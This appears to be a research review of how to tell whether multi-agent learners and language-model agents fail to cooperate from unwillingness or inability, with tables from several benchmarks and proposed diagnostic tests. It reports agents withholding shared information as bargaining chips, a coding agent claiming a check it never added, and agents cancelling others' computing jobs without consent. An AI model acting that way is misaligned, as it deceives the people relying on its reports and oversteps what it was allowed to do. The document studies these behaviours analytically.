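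Sharing a network also correlates the agents' behaviour, even before training. Greedy agents that share one unlabelled network and receive the same input always act alike, so they earn the maximum score in the same-action game and the minimum in the different-actions game. Tessera and colleagues found exactly these scores for the unlabelled network at every team size, with no variation between runs. Its perfect score in the same-action game therefore doesn't show that it learned to coordinate. Separate networks start with different random weights, so their agents disagree from the start, which gives them an advantage in the different-actions game that is also not learned.

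This correlation also matters in a dilemma. When Weng and Lee divided their agents into ten groups, they reduced any interference between agents, but they also made each agent's partners less likely to learn reciprocity at the same time as that agent.

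## Tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a prompt containing its instructions and a record of events so far, then replies with its next actions. Its weights usually stay fixed during a test. When they do, they cannot diverge or oscillate, and one agent's updates cannot undo another's. Habits from earlier training may still show up in the test, and behaviour can drift during an episode because the agents respond to a growing record of what they and others have written.

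The question is therefore whether the agents are unable or unwilling to cooperate. An agent is *unable* if it would fail at its part of the joint task even with every reason to succeed, and *unwilling* if it could do its part but does not. Changing the rewards distinguishes the two less clearly than it does for agents in training, because language models are told about rewards only through text in the prompt. A promised bonus therefore also hints at what the experimenter wants.

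### Sharing that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to remove every selfish reason for agents not to help each other. Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company over 20 rounds. Each starts with ten of the 100 pieces of information. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces chosen at random. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A directory lists who holds what, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, while sending a piece earns nothing and costs nothing. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

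If all the agents ask, answer and submit promptly, a task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in an episode. A scripted policy averaged 204, which serves as the ceiling.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system issues all the requests an agent needs every round, and the agents decide whether to answer and when to submit. They read a shortfall in this condition as unwillingness. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit, so a shortfall would mean inability. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

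| Model | Automated requests | Baseline | Automated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 50.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6% | 38.6% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 78.9% | 89.2% |

The other three models had baselines of 45.8% (DeepSeek-R1), 30.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 5.8% (GPT-4.1-mini). All eight date from 2025.

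Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but withheld information. By contrast, their method gives stronger evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble mainly with asking. It scored 86.4% when the system did the asking and only 25.6% when the system did the answering.

The paper also reports that general capability did not predict performance, with a correlation of 0.16. This is weak evidence because the sample included only eight models, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78.

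### What the automated conditions changed

When requests were automated, o3-mini's score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% and GPT-5-mini's from 38.6% to 18.6%. If automation had only removed an obstacle, no score should have fallen, since even agents that refuse to share would have done about as badly as before. The intervention must therefore have added a new difficulty.

Two measures in the paper's appendix help locate the failure: the share of requests that the agents answered truthfully, and the share of ready tasks that they submitted. A task was ready when an agent already held all four pieces.

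| Model | Requests answered, baseline | Requests answered, automated requests | Ready tasks submitted, baseline | Ready tasks submitted, automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |

In the baseline, o3-mini answered nearly every request, so withholding can explain little of its shortfall there. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests once the system issued them, but still finished half as many tasks. Both models also left many more ready tasks unsubmitted. Reluctance to share does not predict this, because an agent that does it forfeits its own $10,000 as well as the group's.

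The volume of messages may partly explain the decline. In the first round the system issues about 72 requests, because the 20 active tasks each lack 3.6 of their four pieces on average, and it asks again every round for whatever is still missing. For o3-mini, messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and total messages per episode rose from roughly 450 to 820. An agent with that much to read might overlook a finished task. But GPT-5-mini's total hardly changed, at a little over 800 in both conditions, so volume explains its decline less well. Perhaps agents that do not write their own requests lose track of what they are waiting for. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better under the same conditions, so some models could handle the difficulty, whatever its cause.

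Automating the answers also removes the work of answering. An agent that then scores 95% can ask and submit when it has nothing else to do, but it may not manage this while nine others are asking it for data.

It probably removes a delay as well. The agents act in random order, and a holder that has already acted cannot answer a request until the next round. Suppose four different agents hold the four pieces and the order changes every round. All four then act before the requester's next turn only 46% of the time, and otherwise the task takes three rounds instead of two. Tasks then take 2.54 rounds on average, which allows about 157 per episode, or 77% of the ceiling, even if every agent is willing to cooperate and makes no mistakes. The delay shrinks as copies of the pieces spread, so the true percentage should be somewhat higher. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline of 78.9% may reflect very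 little failure of any kind.

Doubling the team to 20 agents made only a modest difference to o3-mini's completion rate, which was 51.4% in the smaller team and 46.8% (187 of 400) in the larger one. The appendix seems to show a much larger drop, and so further evidence that busy agents neglect their own tasks, because it compares the 46.8% with the 95.4% of ready tasks that the smaller team submitted, which is a different measure.

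### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first added explicit instructions to request everything needed, send information to anyone who asked, and submit as soon as possible. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues. The table shows tasks completed and the change from the baseline.

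| Model | Baseline | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+82.6%) | 100.0 (+190.7%) | 42.0 (+22.1%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25.3%) | 123.0 (+19.6%) | 133.0 (+29.4%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99.3%) | 137.3 (+74.5%) | 117.1 (+48.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+5.9%) | 125.8 (−4.7%) | 112.2 (−15.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2.4%) | 162.8 (+1.1%) | 161.8 (+0.5%) |

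If the diagnosis were right, unwilling models should gain most from the bonus and unable ones from the instructions. GPT-5-mini, which the automated conditions marked as unwilling, gained more from the instructions. The paper is inconsistent about this model, listing it among those with cooperation failures but then citing its response to instructions as typical of models limited by competence. The response doesn't show which diagnosis is right, because one of the three instruction lines tells agents to send what others request, and an agent that was able but unwilling to cooperate would also improve by following it. Adding each line separately would show which one produced the gain.

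The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, the clearest apparent sign of unwillingness in the study, but roughly half of the gain came from agents submitting tasks they could already submit, for which the bonus paid nothing. The share of ready tasks they submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, while the share of requests they answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. Dividing completed tasks by the share of ready tasks submitted gives about 77 ready tasks per episode before the bonus and 129 after. The bonus was also larger than it looks. At the start of an episode, the senders earn about $3,600 between them for supplying the missing pieces for one $10,000 task.

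The prompt normally includes a revenue board that marks the agent's own total among the others, which could well invite rivalry. The third remedy hid the scores by removing that board, but it also removed public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, so we can't tell which removal made the difference.

### What the agents wrote about withholding

Each agent also had to fill in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The o3-mini entries can't come from the baseline runs, because o3-mini finished only 27.2 tasks per run when it wrote them. That poor performance makes the 0.1% figure stronger evidence,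 since o3-mini did very badly while writing almost nothing about holding back. Its written reasoning doesn't support the claim that it was unwilling to cooperate.

The entries for o3 do support the claim, since the model described one piece of data as "a great bargaining chip". Such bargaining can also benefit a selfish agent. The agent loses nothing at the time by sending a piece, but if partners supply data only in exchange, it can use a piece it held back to get data in later rounds.

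Some of what Yadav and colleagues count as unwillingness could have been a misunderstanding of the rules. In one entry, o3 wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." That would be sensible if sending a piece meant losing it. The prompt printed in the appendix describes the send action as a way to "transfer" information and does not mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could discover this from its own list after its first transfer, but until then it may have expected to lose whatever it sent. Adding a sentence to the prompt stating that the sender keeps a copy would test this explanation.

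The search method is also limited because it counts every use of "leverage", including the verb that just means "use". The required format puts the actions before the private thoughts, so a model writes its explanation after committing to its moves. The thoughts can still affect later behaviour, because the next round's prompt repeats them. All ten agents read one another's offers, so one proposal to trade can spread through a run, and a thousand entries from five runs amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

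Taken together, the evidence for unwillingness is fair for o3, mixed for GPT-5-mini and poor for o3-mini.

### Coding agents that break each other's work

Other researchers diagnose failures mainly by reading what the agents said and did. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns two agents different features of the same program. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can exchange messages, but neither sees the other's files. They succeed if the merged code passes the tests for both features. A single GPT-5 agent that built both features succeeded on 315 of 652 tasks (48%), while two GPT-5 agents succeeded on 183 (28%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 307 (47%) and 168 (26%).

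The researchers read 50 failed transcripts and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist, which they call a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, a failure of commitment. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as a direct question that got no answer. With only 50 transcripts, the first share could plausibly be from 29% to 56% and the last from 16% to 40%, so even the order of the causes is uncertain.

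The researchers also used GPT-5 to label the visible symptoms in every failed run, such as repeated messages or duplicated work. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. This agreement supports the symptom labels but not the causes, which the researchers assigned by hand because identifying them takes more interpretation.

A transcript shows whether a message arrived before the edit it should have prevented. If the message did arrive in time, the agent can't have failed because it lacked that information. The saved code shows whether a promised change exists. But when an agent reports that it has added a check and the check is missing, the record alone seldom shows whether the agent forgot, tried and failed, or made the report without trying, so it is often unclear whether the agent was unwilling or unable.

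A transcript also cannot show that fixing the flaw would have made the task succeed. Khatua and colleagues found that agents that sent a plan in their first turn ran into merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, against 51.5% for the rest. The pattern held in seven of eight bands of difficulty, so difficulty is less likely to explain the gap. But the agents chose when to plan, and they may have planned first on tasks they understood better.

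The messages that agents sent in the study did not raise their success rate. When the researchers removed the message channel, GPT-5's success rate stayed at 27.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 25.9% to 27.3%. Messages reduced merge conflicts, but an automatic merging step could resolve many of those. In one case the agents exchanged ten messages about which lines of a function each would edit, but never agreed on the default value of a new setting. Better messages might have raised the success rate, and the transcripts suggest what to put in them.

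The October 2026 version adds two comparisons that provide evidence transcripts could not. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten, so splitting the work does not by itself make the tasks infeasible. Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so a lack of coding skill cannot be the whole explanation. The list of failures now combines expectations and commitments and includes trouble with version-control tools.

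### Agents that understand each other and still defect

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) put agents through four classic experiments on human teamwork. One of them, DayTrader, is a social dilemma. Over 30 rounds, each agent can invest privately, which doubles its money, or in a group pot, which is tripled and then split equally among the agents. With three agents, a dollar in the pot returns $1 to the agent that invested it, compared with $2 if invested privately. If all three put in a dollar, each gets back $3. With nine agents, a dollar in the pot returns only 33 cents to its contributor.

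The researchers gave some agents only a persona and the rules, and gave others extra advice drawn from theories of collaboration. The table shows the share of investments that went to the group pot.

| Model | 3 agents, no advice | 3 agents, advice | 9 agents, no advice | 9 agents, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 61.2% | 82.9% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% | 56.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0% | 0.6% |
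| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 83.1% | 0.8% | 64.3% |

In one failed run, the agents told one another that they would all invest privately, because the guaranteed doubling was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". The transcript shows that they understood each other, which rules out a breakdown in communication.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a lapse in "collaborative competence", the ability to work with others, but an incentive conflict is a simpler explanation. The agents' instructions are to maximise their own money, the top earner in each round after the first gets a $90 bonus, and everyone knows which round is last, which removes the threat of later punishment. Defecting followed the agents' instructions and earned them more. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's jump from 0% to 83.1% makes inability still less likely, because neither the weights nor the payoffs changed. The advice was to act as cooperative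 partners and keep a shared goal in view, so it probably changed the agents' aim as much as their skill.

The researchers also questioned the agents after every action. With the advice, GPT-5.5's reported confidence in the group's shared understanding rose from 0.77 to 0.90, while its cooperation barely changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such reports may not reflect how the agents select their actions. The individual percentages should also be read with caution. In another of the four experiments, the accuracy of the group's votes is always a multiple of one third, as it would be in a single session with three agents. If each cell in the table also rests on one session, some of the larger jumps could be luck.

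### Results on later models

Teamwork sometimes helps. *MECoBench* (June 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated physical environments, and most models did better with a second agent. *AgentWorld* (September 2026) reports success rates on collaborative tasks of 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini and 20% for DeepSeek R1-70B. Success rates like these rank the models, but they don't show whether a model failed because it was unwilling or unable to cooperate.

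*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) goes further because it includes interventions as well as transcripts. It compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves every user. In a simulated clinic, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments in a full calendar, which meant moving a routine patient to another time. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.2% of cases, against 84.6% for the single agent. The gap was wider with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 56.9% for teams and 92.6% for the single agent.

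The records showed that in 57% of the cases Opus 5 missed in that condition, the acting agent had every relevant fact by its last action but still did not make the booking. It tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers then told the agents not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to use information regardless of who supplied it, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.

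These agents followed a poor default until someone told them what the task required. They were able to make the bookings, and "unwilling" does not describe them well, since each was acting for the patient it failed. GPT-5-mini could also have been following a poor default in the information-sharing game, where explicit instructions doubled its output. Classifying agents as either unwilling or unable leaves out this possibility.

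In another of their environments, agents competed for a shared computing budget. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually ended better for the group than other episodes of the same scenario, so anyone counting hostile acts in the transcripts would have misjudged which teams were doing badly.

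The newest study, *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 30 November 2026), examined sharing without being asked in 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Argon 4. Five copies of a model each had to learn the same eight hidden mathematical functions, with only eight test points per function. Each copy was scored only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but no other agents, and it contained no instruction to cooperate.

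Stronger models tended to post more messages. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 35 per run and GPT-6.1 Sol about 28, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna posted none. Access to the board raised Argon 4's average score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect, and raised Sol's by about 0.11 and Astra's by about 0.10. These results conflict with the suggestion in the title of Yadav and colleagues' paper that more capable models cooperate less, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

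Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted no messages. Their prompt gave them no reason to think that anybody would read one, so their silence doesn't show that they were unwilling to post. Telling them that four other agents were working on the same functions would show whether they posted nothing because they lacked that information.

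## Why diagnoses are confounded, and tests that separate the causes

Sorting language-model agents into unwilling and unable overlooks those that follow a poor default. Diagnoses of trained policies often have the same weakness, because researchers collect evidence against all but one of the causes they have listed and then blame the one that is left. This fails if the list is incomplete, if several causes act together, or if an experiment changes more than the researcher intended.

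### Why elimination fails

Suppose a researcher thinks incentives, unstable training and a representational limit each have a 30% chance of explaining a failure, with 10% left for any other cause. If experiments rule out the first two, the probability of a representational limit rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, and the probability of an unlisted cause rises to 25%. If the test for instability instead misses it half the time, the probability of a representational limit rises to only 55%.

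Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause policies to fail. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) includes missing exploration and a poor exploration rate in its taxonomy. Either mistake can produce a low score that looks like a failure of the algorithm.

Researchers also tend to blame familiar causes without isolating them. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that people often attribute poor results to noisy gradients, and argues that the shape of the objective can be the real difficulty. Moving targets are another familiar explanation. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tested single agents in small environments where they could compute the correct action values exactly. They replaced one approximate part of Q-learning at a time with an exact version. Moving targets and shifting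 data did little harm when isolated, and values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments with neural networks.

Changing one part alone is harder in multi-agent experiments. Splitting a shared network, for example, also changes how much data each network receives and how similarly the agents behave.

### Three studies that name three causes

Causes can also interact, which can mislead even researchers who change only one thing. Suppose cooperation is 20% when payoffs are harsh, exploration is high and the agents share a network, and removing any one of these conditions raises it to 90%.

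| | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harsh payoffs, high exploration** | 20% | 90% |
| **Harsh payoffs, low exploration** | 90% | 90% |
| **Mild payoffs, high exploration** | 90% | 90% |
| **Mild payoffs, low exploration** | 90% | 90% |

Suppose three teams study the same failure to cooperate. One makes the payoffs milder, sees cooperation rise by 70 points and blames incentives. Another lowers exploration, gets the same rise and blames noisy training. The third gives each agent its own network, also gets the same rise and blames representation. All three measured a real effect, but the effects add up to 210 points when cooperation was only 70 points short. A fourth team that started with all three changes in place and reversed each one separately would find no effect.

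A *full factorial design* runs all eight combinations. Here, sharing a network loses 70 points in the first row and none in the other three. The average loss from sharing is 17.5 points, which matches none of the rows. Because the loss occurs only when all three conditions are present, there is no single answer to how much of it is due to sharing.

The first three teams ran only four of the eight combinations. The other four might give unexpected results, since separate networks could, for instance, need some exploration to find cooperation at all. The full design also needs enough runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points and each combination has 30 runs, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about 5 points. The three-way interaction, which compares differences across all eight combinations, has a standard error of about 10 points.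 An interaction of 70 points would be obvious, but one of 15 could easily be noise.

A clear interaction in cooperation rates does not prove that the causes affect one another. Suppose the action gap starts at +0.80 and each harmful condition lowers it by 0.31, regardless of which others are present.

| Harmful conditions present | Action gap | Cooperation at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | 100% |
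| 1 | +0.49 | 99% |
| 2 | +0.18 | 86% |
| 3 | −0.13 | 21% |

The rates are similar to those in the first table, even though the three effects on the gap are additive. The softmax rule creates the interaction, because lowering a large positive gap barely changes behaviour until the gap nears zero. Researchers who report an interaction therefore need to report the signed gaps too.

Weng and Lee varied exploration and payoffs together, and they write that neither factor alone determines the collapse. This describes an interaction, which fits poorly with their conclusion that the failure is representational. They varied the same two factors for their grouped networks, so they have most of a three-factor design. But for those networks they report collapse thresholds rather than the cooperation levels that readers would need to work out the interaction.

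### The best-response test

A more direct approach tests each cause by itself. For incentives, the researcher freezes every agent but one and calculates what that agent could earn. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, fixing the other policies turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. If V is the agent's expected return, π its current policy and π′ any alternative, the quantity of interest is

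gain = max V(π′, others) − V(π, others)

where the maximum is over all alternatives. A gain of zero means that the agent already plays a best response. Researchers use such gains to measure *exploitability*, which *ApproxED* (2023) describes as how much players can benefit by changing their strategies unilaterally.

To test for an incentive conflict, the researcher freezes the other agents at a cooperative policy and compares what the remaining agent earns by defecting and by cooperating. If defecting earns more, there is an incentive conflict. If cooperating earns more, the incentives allow cooperation and something else kept the agents from it. Freezing the others at a policy of always defecting is uninformative, because defecting is always a best response to it and switching to another policy would therefore bring no gain in either case. The frozen agents should explore as much as they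 did in training, and the researcher should repeat the calculation at the test temperature, because exploration can change which action earns more.

The best example of this test comes from research on pricing software. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), two Q-learning firms learned to charge high prices. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. They interpreted the rival's price cut as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 such pairs. Each firm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so it could face 225 combinations. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

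They then held each firm's rival fixed and computed the exact best response by dynamic programming. This response earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one firm could gain by deviating. The firms kept prices high because they never tried the profitable deviations. Stable cooperation or defection therefore does not show that an agent would earn less by switching to the other.

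There are other explanations for the same high prices. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attributed them to imperfect exploration. The paper also describes a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which agents are right about what happens in normal play but may be wrong about what would happen if they deviated. This concept fits firms that never try a profitable deviation.

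*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), for example, still uses the one-period check. This check can fail in the warehouse example. Suppose D is 0.25, γ is 0.2, and a robot always cooperates with a partner that follows win-stay, lose-shift. The robot's return is 1.25. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, the partner defects forever and the robot's return falls to 1.19. But if the robot always defects, the partner cooperates every second round and the robot's return rises to 1.30. Because the one-period check considers only the single defection, it would wrongly rule out incentives as the cause of a failure to cooperate.

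When testing an agent's best response to frozen partners, the partners must also be the ones it trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired firms from different runs, with learning off, an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. An agent's best response to a partner from another run may be poor evidence of the incentives it faced in training.

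Exact calculation takes little compute with 225 situations but is impossible in large games, where researchers instead train a new agent to exploit the frozen ones. This agent may miss part of the gain. In Leduc poker, a small test game, the neural-network learner of Timbers and colleagues found 86% of the exact gain against a random player. In a much larger poker game, it found 69% of the gain against a player that always calls, while a simpler search method found 99%. Against a random player in that larger game, the learner found 99% and the search found 65%. The safest approach is therefore to try several methods and treat the largest gain as a lower bound. If the new agent uses the same network and algorithm as the agents under test, it may fail for the same reason they did.

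### The imitation test

The second test checks whether the network can represent a cooperative policy. The researcher records what a cooperative policy does for each input and trains a fresh copy of the network to reproduce it. Policy distillation, which transfers a policy from one network to another, works the same way. The correct answers stay fixed, so this training avoids the moving targets of reinforcement learning.

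A network with an expressive limit keeps making mistakes on consistent examples that a more expressive network gets right. With an information limit, the examples contradict one another. If the same input calls for cooperation in half the examples and defection in the other half, no network can get more than 50% right. If the network learns the examples, that rules out both limits for that policy. Interference is still possible, since a network may learn fixed answers well but lose them when rewards and partners keep changing.

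Researchers can sometimes write a policy in by hand to check whether the learner could have represented it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with punishment rules, which fitted exactly into a table the same size as those the firms had learned. The firms' failure to deter deviations was therefore not due to their tables being too small.

Passing the test can also be misleading. Fu and colleagues compared the action values that Q-learning reached with the best possible fit to the correct values, using networks of different sizes. Small networks often ended well short of their best fit. The researchers suggest that a network has to represent all the intermediate values Q-learning passes through, as well as the final ones. A network could therefore copy the finished policy perfectly and still be too limited to learn it. Training it to copy the values from several stages of a successful run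 would test for this.

Records of smooth cooperation also contain few examples of how to respond to defection. If an agent and its four neighbours each defect by accident 1% of the time, independently, all five cooperate in 95% of rounds, and all five defect in about one round in ten billion. A policy trained to copy such records could score 95% without learning to reciprocate. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) includes a game in which an opponent can exploit the copied policy only after one particular sequence of eight moves. Random exploration needs about 128 attempts on average to reach that point. A copied policy became unexploitable when a more directed search supplied the missing examples.

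### The restart test

The third test starts training from the cooperative policy and leaves everything else unchanged. The researcher repeats the best-response calculation during training. If the agents abandon cooperation while it still yields more reward than defecting, the cause is instability or interference. If defecting had begun to yield more reward by the time they switched, incentives are enough to explain the switch. If cooperation lasts, training can maintain it, so the original agents failed to reach it, as in the Climb Game.

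Even a single agent can reach a solution and then fail to keep it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports results on DeepSea, a task with a reward that is hard to find. At one difficulty level, the A2C algorithm reached the goal at least once in 12 of 15 runs, yet its success rate at the end of training was zero. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) compares the best experience an agent ever generated with the performance of its learned policy, and finds that the best experience was two to three times better. A large gap suggests that the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn from it, while a small one suggests that it never found any.

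That measure can mislead in a dilemma. With D at 0.25, an agent earns the most in an episode where it exploits cooperators for 1.25 a round, which it cannot repeat once they respond. The group's total reward better indicates whether the agents ever found cooperation.

For a simple case, theory predicts the result of a restart. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two agents sharing a table keep playing win-stay, lose-shift once they have learned it and stopped exploring. During steady cooperation, they update only one entry, the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. With the warehouse payoffs, this value converges to 1 / (1 − γ) and stays above the value of defecting. Exploration removes this protection because the agents then also update other entries.

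A careless restart can destroy cooperation by itself. Suppose the researcher copies the cooperative choices into a Q-network but leaves all its values near zero. With cooperating partners, the first targets are about 1 for cooperating and 1.25 for defecting, because the network's estimates of later rewards are near zero. Training would push the agents towards defection even if cooperation gave a higher long-run return. The restart therefore needs accurate values as well as the right choices, and a target network and replay buffer that match both.

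It also needs time. The agents of Goll and colleagues seemed settled on cooperation for about two million steps before they began to oscillate.

| Cause | Which earns more among cooperators? | Can the network copy a cooperative policy? | What happens after a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive conflict | Defecting | Yes | Agents learn to defect |
| Settling in the worse of two equilibria | Cooperating | Yes | Cooperation lasts |
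| Optimisation instability | Cooperating | Yes | Cooperation breaks down or comes and goes |
| Expressive limit | Cooperating, for an agent without the limit | No, though the examples agree | The network cannot start from the policy |
| Information limit | Cooperating, for an agent with the missing input | No, because the examples conflict | The network cannot start from the policy |
| Interference | Cooperating | Yes | Cooperation breaks down with shared weights and lasts with separate ones |

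The table applies only when a failure has a single cause. If exploration both weakens the incentives and disturbs the learning, the tests have to be run at several exploration temperatures to see which happens first.

### Testing a game with 32 inputs

Weng and Lee's grid game is small enough for all three tests, and their code is public. Training their shared network with weak exploration also produces a policy that cooperates at high rates.

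The imitation test is hardly needed here, because the network can represent any set of 64 action values, including those it would pass through in training. Five bits of input are also enough, since the cooperative policy cooperates in the test phase with no more than that.

For the best-response test, the researcher would give all 900 agents the cooperative policy and run pairs of simulations that differ in one action. A chosen agent cooperates once in one copy and defects once in the other, and then both copies continue with the same policies. The average difference in the agent's return is the true signed gap for its current input. With γ at 0.99, the first 500 rounds account for more than 99% of the total discount weight. If neighbours cooperate half the time and rounds are independent, about 4,000 pairs per input would measure the gap with a standard error of 0.05. Using the same random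 numbers in both copies should reduce the number of pairs needed, provided the effect of the changed action dies out.

Repeating these trials at higher temperatures would show whether exploration turns the true gap negative. If it does, incentives explain at least part of the collapse. If the true gap stays positive while the network's estimate of it shrinks, the network has learned the wrong values. The trials check only single changes of action, so the researcher should also train one new agent, with its own table of 64 values, against 899 frozen ones.

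The restart would load the cooperative network and resume training at different temperatures. If cooperation broke down at a constant temperature of 0.10, that would show that training can undo it without strong exploration. A second version would raise the temperature to 1 and lower it again. If cooperation then disappeared and did not return, even though cooperating was still the better choice among cooperators at 0.10, the agents would be stuck in the worse equilibrium, like the hunters in the Stag Hunt.

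Another control replaces the network with a single table of 64 values that all 900 agents read and update. This *shared table* keeps the payoffs, inputs and exploration the same but removes the hidden layer, so an update for one input no longer changes the values for another. If cooperation still fell with exploration as it did with the network, the hidden layer would not be necessary for the collapse. If agents using the table kept cooperating where those using the network failed, the likely cause would be interference between inputs or slow fitting by the network.

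The comparison is fair only if the researcher trains the table with the rest of the original procedure. For example, Weng and Lee's targets add up rewards over five steps where possible, so the table's targets should too. The researcher would have to try several learning rates, because the same rate has a different effect in a table.

The shared table still averages the experience of agents that see the same five bits in different surroundings. Giving each agent its own table would remove that averaging, but each entry would then receive only about 1,500 experiences on average over 95,000 training steps, compared with 1.3 million in the shared table. Separate tables would therefore need much longer training before we could draw conclusions from their failure.

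In two-player experiments, Bertrand and colleagues' agents failed to cooperate when exploration was high, even though they shared a table, so it would not be surprising if cooperation collapsed with a shared table. The same researchers also trained a shared deep Q-network that started from always defecting. Its exploration fell from completely random play to 1%, and it learned win-stay, lose-shift. So strong early exploration in a shared network does not always prevent cooperation, at least with two players and enough time at low exploration.

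### Hidden gifts: a cause outside the three

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) describes a task that none of the three usual explanations fits well. Two agents move around a small grid with one shared key and a separate locked door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 if both doors open. To earn that extra reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it so that the second can pick it up. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so the second agent cannot tell whether the first dropped the key or never held it. The researchers call such unseen help a *hidden gift*.

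Nine algorithms, all with some memory of the episode, ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Several stopped dropping the key.

Incentives are a poor explanation, because an agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key. But it also gains nothing from dropping the key until its partner has learned to pick it up and use it. Early in training, keeping and dropping the key therefore earn almost the same reward, so the agents have little reason to prefer dropping it, even though the joint reward depends on it.

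The researchers next added to each agent's input whether its door was open and whether it held the key, but this did not help any of the four algorithms they tried. When they then added the agent's own last action, an ordinary policy gradient method opened both doors far more often than random agents did, but the three specialised multi-agent algorithms still failed.

An agent that knows its door is open and that it holds the key already knows enough to drop the key. Seeing its last action adds nothing it needs for that choice, but can help the learner connect the drop with a reward that arrives many steps later. It would therefore be misleading here to apply the usual reasoning that an input that restores cooperation reveals an information limit. Malenfant and Richards instead describe the obstacle as *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward.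 Agents that received their last eight actions in order did well, but shuffling those actions cut their success almost to zero.

The results of changing the reward are just as easy to misread. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made the agents learn faster. The bonus mainly brought the reward closer to the action that earned it, but the faster learning might look like evidence of an incentive conflict. A penalty for keeping the key after using it seemed to make agents avoid the key entirely.

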